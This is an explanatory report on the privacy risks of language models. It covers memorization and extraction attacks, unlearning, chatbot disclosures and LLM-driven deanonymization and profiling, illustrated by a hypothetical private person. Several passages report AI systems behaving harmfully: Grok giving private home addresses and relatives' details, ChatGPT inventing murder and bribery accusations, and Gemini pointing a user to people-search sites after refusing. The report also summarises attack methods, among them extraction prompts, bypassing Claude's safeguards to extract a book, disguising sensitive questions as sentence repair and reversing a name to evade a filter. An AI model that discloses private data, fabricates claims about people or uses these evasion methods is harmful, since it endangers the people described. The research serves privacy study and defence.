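Those 16 outputs don't show how often GPT-2 revealed private details in normal use, because the researchers had picked the candidates most likely to be memorized. They also don't show how likely an attack on a specific person was to succeed, because the researchers didn't target anyone in particular.

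GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web. In another output, it combined unrelated memorized passages and described a real murder but named a victim of a different crime as the killer. Memorization can therefore contribute to false statements about real people as well as to the disclosure of true facts.

### The attack on ChatGPT

ChatGPT at first seemed much safer. When Nasr and colleagues tried ordinary extraction methods on GPT-3.5, only 0.02% of its output belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens, versus about 0.85% for a comparable OpenAI model built to continue text.

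The researchers then found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and sometimes output raw training text. They recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages for $200 in usage fees. They identified these passages by searching nine terabytes of public training data. The longest was over 4,000 characters.

They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found real ones in 16.9%, or about 2,500. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones, and the rest apparently contained invented ones. The search covered web addresses and fax numbers as well as names, birthdays and home addresses. Elsewhere the paper mentions details of "dozens of individuals", so many of the 2,500 outputs presumably concerned businesses or repeated the same people.

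The 16.9% figure applies to the output of this attack, not to what ChatGPT's users normally saw. The attack didn't work on the other commercial models the team tried. The team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. But the experiment shows that training a model to behave like an assistant can hide memorized text without removing it.

It also shows that a failed test proves little. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave ChatGPT the beginning of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already reproduced every one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but a failed one doesn't rule it out. This supports the EDPB's warning about relying on known attacks to show that a model is anonymous.

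### A name on one page and a name on thousands

Repetition, model size and prompt length all affect what an attack can recover. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured these effects in the GPT-Neo models, which were also trained on the Pile, using passages that appeared in that dataset between two and about 900 times.

The share of passages that a model could reproduce rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 to 100 copies had about the same effect as going from 100 to 1,000. Making the model ten times larger raised the share by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with six billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt. These percentages come from a sample chosen to include many repeated passages, and a model memorizes a much smaller share of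 the whole corpus.

The copies can all be on one page. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues tested web links that all appeared in a single document. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra help. If each reply on Ruth's neighbourhood forum quoted the original complaint, one thread could repeat her address dozens of times, and software that removes duplicate pages would not catch the repetition.

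Text that appears often may also be easier to predict, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, therefore added biographies of invented people to training data, choosing at random how many copies of each to include, up to 256. They then tried to recover details such as a birthplace or an email address from the trained models.

For a model with eight billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for nearly perfect recovery if the researchers supplied most of the rest of the biography. Success fell significantly when they supplied only the name. A stranger who knows only Ruth's name would therefore have the hardest task. Her neighbour could write a much better prompt, but he would learn less from the answer because he already knows her address.

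The same biographies had less effect when the researchers increased the corpus to 500 billion tokens. If memorization depended only on a detail's share of the corpus, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion used for the larger Apertus model. But larger models need fewer copies to memorize a detail, so 2,400 is not a reliable threshold.

The order of the training data also matters. In a smaller model, details that appeared only in the first quarter of training could no longer be extracted at the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than details spread throughout. Ruth's risk may therefore depend partly on when the forum post appears in training, which neither she nor a privacy regulator would normally know.

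If a politician's birthplace appears on thousands of pages, a model encounters it many times and in many wordings. Wei and colleagues found that, at high levels of repetition, a large model that had seen reworded biographies answered better from a name alone than one that had seen exact copies. The birthplace is therefore easy to recover with a short question. Ruth's diagnosis appears on one page and her address on two, unless other sites have copied them, so a model is much less likely to reproduce either.

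The Cologne court assumed that information mentioned only once would probably disappear in the mass of data. The experiments support that assumption, but it doesn't always hold. GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in just one training document.

### How much can a model store?

A model doesn't have room for most of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which a model can reproduce only by storing it. The models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites other research that puts the figure closer to two bits.

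A model with 70 billion parameters could store about 31 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, which is about a sixtieth of a bit for each token in a training set of 15 trillion. The experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so these figures are extrapolations. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model is full, further data makes it memorize less about particular examples and learn more general patterns.

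Because of this limit, a model can't simply be an archive of the web, but Ruth can take little reassurance from that. A street and house number might need only a few dozen bits, so the model could store them while discarding almost everything else on the page. Its total capacity doesn't determine which facts it keeps.

### Whole books, from some models

The best evidence that recent models can store long texts comes from research on copyright. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorized some books about ten times more extensively than the researchers' worst-case estimates. The results varied greatly between books. In the later experiments by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized between 31% and 69% of each of three books but effectively nothing of a fourth, although all four were in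 its training data.

Commercial chatbots have more safeguards, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues still recovered book text from four of them in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). After bypassing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of it without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

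These percentages show that a large amount of memorized text can remain extractable despite companies' refusals and filters. They don't measure how likely a model is to reveal a private person's address, because a famous novel has many copies and quotations online. A model that reveals no memorized text now may reveal some after further training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that extra training on one author's books led models to reproduce books by other authors.

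### Newer tests of personal data

Developers' own tests are more reassuring. Google checked its Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 models for memorized training text and ran that text through software that detects personal information. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the software found none. This result is more convincing because the software uses broad rules and tends to flag too much.

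But Google looked for personal information only in outputs that its test had already classified as memorized. That test detects only exact or close copies of training text, so it would miss an address that a model reproduced in a new sentence. It also makes only one attempt per passage, and the Pythia results show that repeated attempts can recover text that a single attempt misses.

Outside researchers still find personal data when they look for it directly. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters, using 5,000 prompts that named nobody. The replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron archive. The researchers counted only addresses they could verify in the training data, because language models readily make up plausible ones.

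A larger experiment tested whether further training can make memorized data easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), researchers rewarded three models, with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, for answering factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, the models revealed more of the Enron addresses they had memorized in pretraining. The researchers also checked for decoy addresses absent from the training data. The models never produced any, so they were recalling addresses and not just guessing more often.

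The models' reasoning and refusals stayed largely the same, so the usual checks before a release would probably miss the change. Developers therefore need to repeat privacy tests after each stage of training. However, the experiment covered only English email addresses from one American company, so it doesn't show that the same training would reveal home addresses or illnesses.

Google's VaultGemma model offers more protection because Google trained it with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests found no memorization. The method works best for people like Ruth, whose details are on very few pages. Carlini and colleagues point out that it doesn't prevent memorization of text with many copies and usually makes training more expensive and the model less capable.

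### Can Ruth prove that a model trained on her page?

Someone who wants to object to the use of a page may first need evidence that a developer used it. A membership inference attack is meant to provide this evidence by testing whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. The attack doesn't require the model to reproduce the text.

Membership inference works poorly for single pages. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the most powerful versions of the attack on models with up to one billion parameters. In practical settings, the probability that the attack ranked a random training text above a random text from outside the training data was below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

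One page has only a slight effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes another difficulty, that web pages often overlap. The model might predict the text of the newspaper story about Ruth's ward well because it trained on a reprint, even if the original wasn't in its training data. The distinction hardly matters for Ruth, since the reprint also names her, but it could matter to the newspaper.

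*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that testing many documents together gives better results. The newspaper could combine weak signals from thousands of its articles. Ruth has only five pages, one of which she controls, so in practice she has to rely on the developer to tell her whether it used them.

### Removing one person's data can expose someone else's

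Right-to-deletion laws treat each request as a matter between one person and one company. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that a request can also affect other people whose information is in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted Enron email addresses, each only once. They then prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and counted the addresses in its output.

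Next, they removed every address they had extracted and repeated the fine-tuning from the original model. Those addresses no longer appeared, but the same prompts now produced others that had been hidden. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of removal. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Repeating the training without removing anything exposed fewer, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect.

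The newly exposed addresses had probably been close to extractable from the start, since the original model already assigned them unusually high probability. Deleting the addresses of Ruth and several others might make the model more likely to output somebody else's.

Adding data caused a similar problem. The researchers extracted 57 addresses when the training text included half of them, and 283 when it included all of them. Addresses included from the start also became easier to extract, by a factor of more than seven for the first tenth. In a separate experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text with similar names. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and retrained the model, only 10 of these addresses could still be extracted.

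These were small fine-tuning experiments on one kind of data, though the team saw similar delayed effects in newer models from Google and Meta. They suggest that masking has an advantage over deletion, because it removes the same kind of identifier for everyone and so leaves fewer addresses to be exposed. They don't show that deletion makes people worse off overall.

### The limits of unlearning

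Borkar and colleagues could retrain their model after every removal because it was small. Doing that for a large commercial model would be very expensive, so researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which adjusts an existing model to try to remove the influence of particular data. A survey, *SoK* (2025), distinguishes between methods intended to remove information and methods intended only to suppress it. It lists verification as an unsolved problem.

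Many methods for making models forget information fail when testers change the question. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information after someone rephrased or translated a question. Output filters have a similar weakness. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a filter blocked every word-for-word copy of the training data but let through slightly altered versions of the same information.

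If Ruth asks a developer to delete her address from a trained model, the developer can show her that the model no longer produces it in a set of tests, but can't rule out that some other prompt would produce it. Retraining the model without the pages that contain her address would give her much better assurance, if the developer found every copy first.

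## What chatbots say about named private people

Most people who are curious about Ruth Hallam will ask a chatbot an ordinary question about her, such as where she lives, rather than run an extraction attack. The model may give the right address from its training, give a false one, refuse to answer, or search the web and repeat the address on the people-search site.

A chatbot's correct answer about a private person may be a guess. If a model never trained on a page about someone named Ruth, its output could still correctly describe her as a woman who speaks English, because that is likely given her name. Researchers studying what a model has learned about private individuals therefore have to separate learned facts from correct guesses.

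### What models associate with an ordinary name

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 open models on 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half had a strong presence on Wikipedia and half a weak one. The test takes a true sentence, such as "Jane's profession is biologist", and measures how improbable the model rates it, then repeats this with 100 other professions. If the true profession comes out as most closely tied to Jane, the model has made the association.

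Some facts are likely for almost anyone, so Staufer scored each candidate like this:

score = (surprise for "this person" − surprise for Jane) − the average of the same difference for look-alike names

The part in brackets removes what the model predicts for people in general. The rest uses scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe", to remove what the model infers from how the name looks.

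Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known. These strict scores fall if a model gets a fact right in one wording of the question and wrong in another. A user who gets no answer can rephrase the question, and if one correct answer in eleven wordings had been enough, the model would have scored over 80% for the well-known group. Staufer points out that this lenient count may be closer to the GDPR's standard, which depends on whether someone could get the data by reasonably foreseeable means.

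Larger models did not reliably associate more facts with people. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.7% for the lesser-known group, less than the 8B version. A 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral had no associations for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer suspects that Mistral had filtered or deduplicated the training data. Even the lesser-known group is better documented than Ruth, who has no Wikidata entry.

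#### A test on 303 ordinary people

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, extended the method to commercial models and to people without any public profile. Outsiders can't score whole sentences in most commercial models, so the researchers gave the models sentences to repair. For someone who lives in Bristol, the model receives "Ruth Hallam's residence is Br" and must complete the last word. It also receives 20 versions in which a random pair of letters replaces "Br". Each of the 21 versions is sent in up to five wordings, which makes about 105 requests for one fact. The researchers then record the most common answer and how strongly the answers converge on it.

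The method was first tested on eight models, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The answers converged much more for the famous people, so the method detects something about real individuals. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%, which is hard to explain by luck. But convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked which hand someone writes with, and "+1" when asked for a phone number.

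In the main study, 303 adults from 19 EU countries entered their own names, chose which details to test on GPT-4o, and judged the results. The model's top answer was correct 45% of the time, but accuracy varied greatly between details.

| Detail | Participants who tested it | Correct | Participant said it was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
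| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Number of children | 21 | 48% | 10% |
| Place of residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The study's main finding is that GPT-4o got 11 of 50 details right at least 60% of the time. One of the 11 was the number of people the participant had killed. GPT-4o got this right for seven of the eight participants who tried it, presumably because the answer was zero.

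Staufer and Morehouse argue that guessing doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's correct answers. The model also did fairly well for people with blue eyes, a rarer trait that it would have missed if it had always given the most common answer. It was correct on 61% of the details that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32% of the others.

Both arguments have weaknesses. The prompts included the first two letters of the true answer, and "bl" suggests blue eyes whoever the person is. The random letter pairs always contained a vowel, so they could never include "bl". The researchers corrected for what the model would say about "this person", which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect. The difference between online and offline details may also arise because easily guessed facts, such as someone's sex, are often online too. Occupation is a better test because it is often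 online but hard to guess from a name. GPT-4o got it right for only two of 30 people.

Other results also suggest that models infer answers from people's names. Accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for those who did not. People with rare names got slightly less accurate answers than people with common ones, even though a rare name should help a model recall a particular person.

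A companion paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), accepts that the output alone can't show where a correct answer came from. The source may be a memorized record, cues in the prompt, several indirect details combined, or what is true of most people. Adding context, as in "Jane Doe from Stuttgart", helps single out one Jane Doe but may also steer the model towards a stereotype of people from Stuttgart.

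For Ruth, the results fit the evidence from extraction attacks. GPT-4o probably couldn't have produced her diagnosis or phone number from her name alone. But there is little evidence on those two details, because participants avoided testing what worried them most. Even if the model could correctly name a medical condition for 28% of people, a test of nine people would find it wrong on all nine about one time in twenty. The study also tested places of residence only as a word or two, such as a city, not as street addresses.

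Guesses can still affect the people they describe. A landlord who asks a chatbot about an applicant's sexual orientation may act on the answer whether the model recalled it or inferred it from the applicant's name. Participants regarded only 4% of the answers as privacy violations, but 72% wanted to be able to correct or erase what models say about them.

### Developers' rules on private information

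Whether a user sees what a model has learned depends partly on the developer's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to disclose people's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". This is a "root" rule, the highest level, so neither users nor businesses that build on the models can override it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls the document OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour.

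The examples in the October 2025 version show that the rule depends on the kind of information and the person's role. A model should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. It should list estate agents with their contact details, because they want clients to call. It should refuse a user's request for the home addresses and social security numbers of everyone at a company, even if the data has leaked.

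Under this rule, ChatGPT should withhold Ruth's address even though two of her five pages contain it. The rule is stricter than California's privacy law, which treats at least part of the people-search listing as public. It also contrasts with OpenAI's argument in Canada that people who post openly should expect others to crawl their posts. OpenAI treats public access as a reason to collect a page but not as enough reason to repeat its contents, much as ITIF recommends.

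The rule is less clear about the eviction record and the neighbour's complaint. Neither is contact information, and the *Model Spec* says only that what counts as private depends partly on context.

There is also an exception for text that users supply themselves. If someone uploads an alumni directory, the model may turn it into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. The neighbour could paste in his forum post and have ChatGPT summarise it, address included. The exception covers only material in the conversation itself, so a link to the post would not be enough. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the information gains little from reformatting it. That is convincing for one post, but sorting a long list of people by address could make the list much more useful to a stalker.

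OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the document fully. In the study of European participants, GPT-4o named people's sexual orientation when the researchers presented the request as a sentence to repair. They used the developer API, which has fewer safety filters than the ChatGPT app, and GPT-4o is an older model. Still, the result suggests that a model can fail to recognize a request for sensitive information if the user disguises it.

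xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, took a different approach in late 2025. Its terms of service prohibited users from "violating a person's privacy", but the model card for Grok did not list requests for personal information among the harmful requests that its filters should reject, according to Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. A term of service gives xAI grounds to act against a user who looks up Ruth's address. It doesn't stop Grok from giving the address first.

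### Home addresses from Grok

Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the technology news site Futurism, tested how Grok behaved in practice. Futurism gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". The results were:

- ten correct and current home addresses;
- seven home addresses that had once been correct;
- four correct work addresses;
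- about a dozen answers with details of other people, often lists of people with similar names.

Grok flatly refused only once. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined similar requests on privacy grounds. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

A few days earlier, Grok had apparently posted the home address of Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, after he shared a picture of his front lawn (Wilkins, *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*). The OECD's incident monitor classed the disclosures as a harm that had already happened rather than just a risk (*Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, 2025).

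The test was small, and Futurism didn't explain how it chose the names, so ten out of 33 is not a reliable estimate of how often Grok would find a random American's address. Futurism also didn't publish counts for the other chatbots. But Grok refused only once while the others refused consistently, and that difference is too large to be an accident of the sample.

Grok was probably looking up the addresses. Models rarely memorize details that appear on only a few pages, and lists of namesakes with current and former addresses are typical of people-search sites. Harrison Dupré also thought Grok was combining such sites with social media and workplace pages. If so, masking Ruth's address in Grok's training data would have made little difference. Removing her listing from the people-search site, which California's Delete Act lets her request, would have helped more.

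Three chatbots refused and one complied because the companies had made different choices about what their products should disclose, not because of any legal carve-out. All four companies operate in the United States under the same privacy laws, and their chatbots can draw on much the same web. People-search sites generally don't break federal privacy law.

A refusal may only delay a determined user. After Gemini declined to give a home address, EPIC, a US privacy group, asked where else to look. Gemini listed Whitepages, TruePeopleSearch, Spokeo and AnyWho, and described what each offered. A model that withholds Ruth's address and then recommends the site that lists it gives her little protection, although anyone could find those sites with a search engine.

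### The crimes that ChatGPT invented

Refusals are designed for true information that someone wants to keep private, so they did not help Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim, Norway. Fortune (2025) reported that when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence.

Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* adds that the age gap between two of the sons was close to the real one. These details made the crimes more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

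The Decoder notes that nobody has established where ChatGPT got the correct details about the family. The model may have learned them from a page about the family and then continued with a kind of story common in news reports. GPT-2 did something similar when it put a real victim's name into a story about an unrelated murder. Coincidence is also possible. GPT-4o gave the right number of children for almost half of the participants who asked. Among the millions of people who look themselves up, a few will see several details that are right by chance, and those cases are the most likely to become complaints.

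In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. According to an article carried by Youboox, noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and researching ways to make its models more accurate.

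ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces noyb's response that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer saying it may be untrue. This seems right for an accusation of murder. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes Holmen as saying that some people think there is no smoke without fire. Such readers can't learn from a general warning which part of the answer is wrong.

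Exemptions for public data offer OpenAI little help here. The murder story was never on a public page, and California's exclusion for matters of public concern requires the information to be true. It is harder to say whether a false sentence that a model generates once is personal data that someone has a right to correct. Staufer and Morehouse propose that regulators treat a model's consistent statements about a person as personal data, true or not, but not extend rights of correction or erasure to inconsistent guesses. If ChatGPT generated the murder story in only one conversation in a thousand, their proposal might leave Holmen without a remedy.

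Their reason is that a developer can't correct an association the model doesn't have. But the damage depends on who reads the answer, and one employer or neighbour reading it may be enough. Staufer and colleagues themselves warn that inconsistent answers don't remove the risk. A rule could address both points by requiring the developer to stop the model from making a specific false accusation once someone reports it, whether or not the model makes it consistently.

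### Blocking a name

OpenAI had already used a crude way to prevent such accusations. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

ChatGPT had invented stories about at least two of these men. According to TechSpot, it said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower, and that Turley, a law professor, had been involved in a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI settled with him out of court. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* interprets the blocks as a way to avoid legal threats.

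An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database explains that a hard-coded filter stopped ChatGPT's output before it reached the user. That is why users could not get around the filter by typing the name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it, a trick 404 Media describes. The filter still caught the name in the answer.

The filter left the model's weights unchanged. Willison (2024), a software developer, pointed out that it blocked the names only in the ChatGPT apps, not in the API. A business that built its own chatbot on the same model could still have shown its customers the false story about Hood. Staufer argues more generally that filters don't remove memorized content from a model and may not be enough to prevent leaks.

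A name filter also misses answers that never use the name. Someone could ask about "the mayor who exposed the bribery scandal" or, in Ruth's case, about the nurse at number 14. Adding her address to the blocklist would catch more of these answers, but the filter would have to recognise different ways of writing the address.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it, because a list of names does not distinguish one David Mayer from another. 404 Media could not tell which one OpenAI had meant to block. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* notes that teachers and programmers could run into the filter in ordinary work, for instance if a class list includes a pupil called David Faber. A website owner could also put a blocked name on a page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

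OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer" but kept several other names blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI told Canada's regulators that it can now also block individual details about public figures.

If OpenAI blocked the name "Ruth Hallam" entirely, ChatGPT could no longer reveal her address or her eviction. It also couldn't quote what she told the newspaper about staffing, or answer questions about a novelist with the same name. A filter that blocked her name only when it appeared with her address would allow most of these answers, but it would also let through the eviction and any invented story about her.

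Search engines can target information more precisely, because Europe's right to be forgotten lets a person ask Google to remove a particular page from the results for searches on their name. Staufer cites figures showing that Google received an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses, 84% of them from private individuals. Removing the neighbour's post from searches for "Ruth Hallam" would leave the newspaper story and every other Ruth Hallam's pages in the results. A chatbot that retrieves pages could exclude particular pages for particular names in the same way. When a model answers from its weights, there is no web address to remove, so the developer has to filter by name or by content, and both methods make errors.

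## Finding and identifying people with search and inference

Removing a page from the search results for "Ruth Hallam" doesn't protect her from someone trying to find out who wrote her anonymous post. A language model can infer details she never stated, such as her job or town, and then search the web for a person who matches. It can also start from her name and piece together details of her life from scattered pages. It can do both without having memorized any facts about her.

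### Inferring facts from what people write

Suppose Ruth also complains about her hospital on a nurses' forum, under a pseudonym. She never gives her location, but she mentions a night bus and a ward that closed last spring, and she uses a regional word for a bread roll. Someone who knows the area could guess the town from these details, and a model often can too.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal information from text. They found that models could use Reddit posts to infer traits such as location, occupation and income on a scale not previously possible. Neither anonymizing the text nor the models' safety training did much to prevent this.

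An inferred trait, such as being a nurse, fits many people in any one town, but combining traits quickly reduces the number of people who match. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans.

Writing style can also identify a person. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, with no web access or list of possible authors, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Other models scored between 5% and 49%. The reviews had never been public. The researchers knew who wrote them because one of the researchers had co-chaired the conference's programme committee, according to 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*.

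This method depends on training, because a model recognises an author only if it has seen enough of that person's other writing. Academics publish a lot under their own names, but Ruth has only one blog post, so a model probably can't recognise her style yet. Heavy users of social media are more exposed. The same model gave the right username for 69% of comments by people with more than 500 Reddit posts in the past year, though a username is not a legal name.

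### Precision, recall and the number of candidates

Recall and precision, the measures used to test masking tools, also describe how well software identifies people. Here, recall is the share of findable people whom the software names correctly, and precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct.

A hypothetical program compares 100 anonymous accounts with a pool of named candidates that includes all 100 account holders. It correctly matches 60 of the accounts, and it makes one false match in every 100,000 comparisons with the wrong person.

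| Candidates in the pool | Correct matches | False matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 | 60% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 60 | 100 | 60% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 60% | 6% |

The software is equally good in every row, but with a million candidates, nearly all the matches it reports are false. Its operator can restore precision by requiring stronger evidence for a match, but this lowers recall.

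Precision also suffers if many of the anonymous writers are not in the pool at all. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, express this as

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match in the pool. Of those accounts, the software names a share T correctly and a share M wrongly. It also wrongly names a share F of the accounts without a match. If T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%, precision is 96% when every account has a match and 33% when one in a hundred does.

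### Linking anonymous accounts to names

Older methods of deanonymization, which means identifying the people behind anonymous data, needed structured records. In 2006, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on a film website. Lermen and colleagues asked whether language models could do the same with ordinary posts.

Any such test is hard to check because people who are really anonymous haven't revealed who they are, so the researchers used two substitutes. They found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They also split individual Reddit users' posts into two halves and tried to match the halves. The table gives recall at 99% precision. The older method in it is adapted from the Netflix attack.

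| Test | Candidates | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

People who wrote more were much easier to match. In the film test, at 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who mentioned at least ten.

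In another experiment, the researchers gave descriptions of 338 Hacker News users to an agent, a model that plans and runs its own web searches. It correctly named 67% of them at 90% precision, for $1–4 each.

Recall fell slowly as the pool grew. With LinkedIn profiles and 90% precision, it was 68% for 1,000 candidates and 55% for 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate to about 45% for a million. They also estimate that recall would still be at least 9%, at the same precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is less reliable because they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. By their formula, the software could wrongly name only about one in a million such accounts, and 5,000 is too few to detect so rare an error.

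The people in these tests were also easier to find than most, because they had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn and so weren't trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their recall, but argue that false matches should be no more common among other people.

Real interviews give a lower estimate. Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published work, and Lermen and colleagues' agent apparently identified nine of 33. Both studies looked at scientists who had discussed their research, which is often published under their names. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the identifications in any of these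 studies.

Wen and Li therefore generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of cases. Three models with downloadable weights did so in 15–28% of cases without web search, so what they had learned in training contributed too. The people in this study had sought an audience and had web pages about them, so they are poor proxies for Ruth.

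The models were often wrong, but their confidence ratings helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For six set-ups, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97% when the researchers counted only the answers that the model had marked as highly confident. An attacker can apply the same filter, but a careless user may skip it and blame a stranger for what somebody else wrote.

### Compiling a life from public pages

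Someone who knows Ruth's name may want to find out everything else about her. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can consult online, including commercial databases. About 140 volunteers agreed to let it investigate them, and 89 read their dossiers and completed a questionnaire. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* that the average dossier was 12,800 words long and cost about $100.

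The volunteers could check the dossiers against their own lives, which avoids the usual problem of verifying the facts. They rated accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to discover. In one dossier, overlapping dates for two relationships revealed an affair. Another contained a home address that the volunteer believed was not online.

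The researchers also hired three private investigators and asked them 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. In about four hours per person, the investigators answered 55% correctly at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70. The test was small, and it put the investigators at a disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses or visit places. But they could use their usual paid databases and AI tools, and the agent still answered 15 questions that none of them could.

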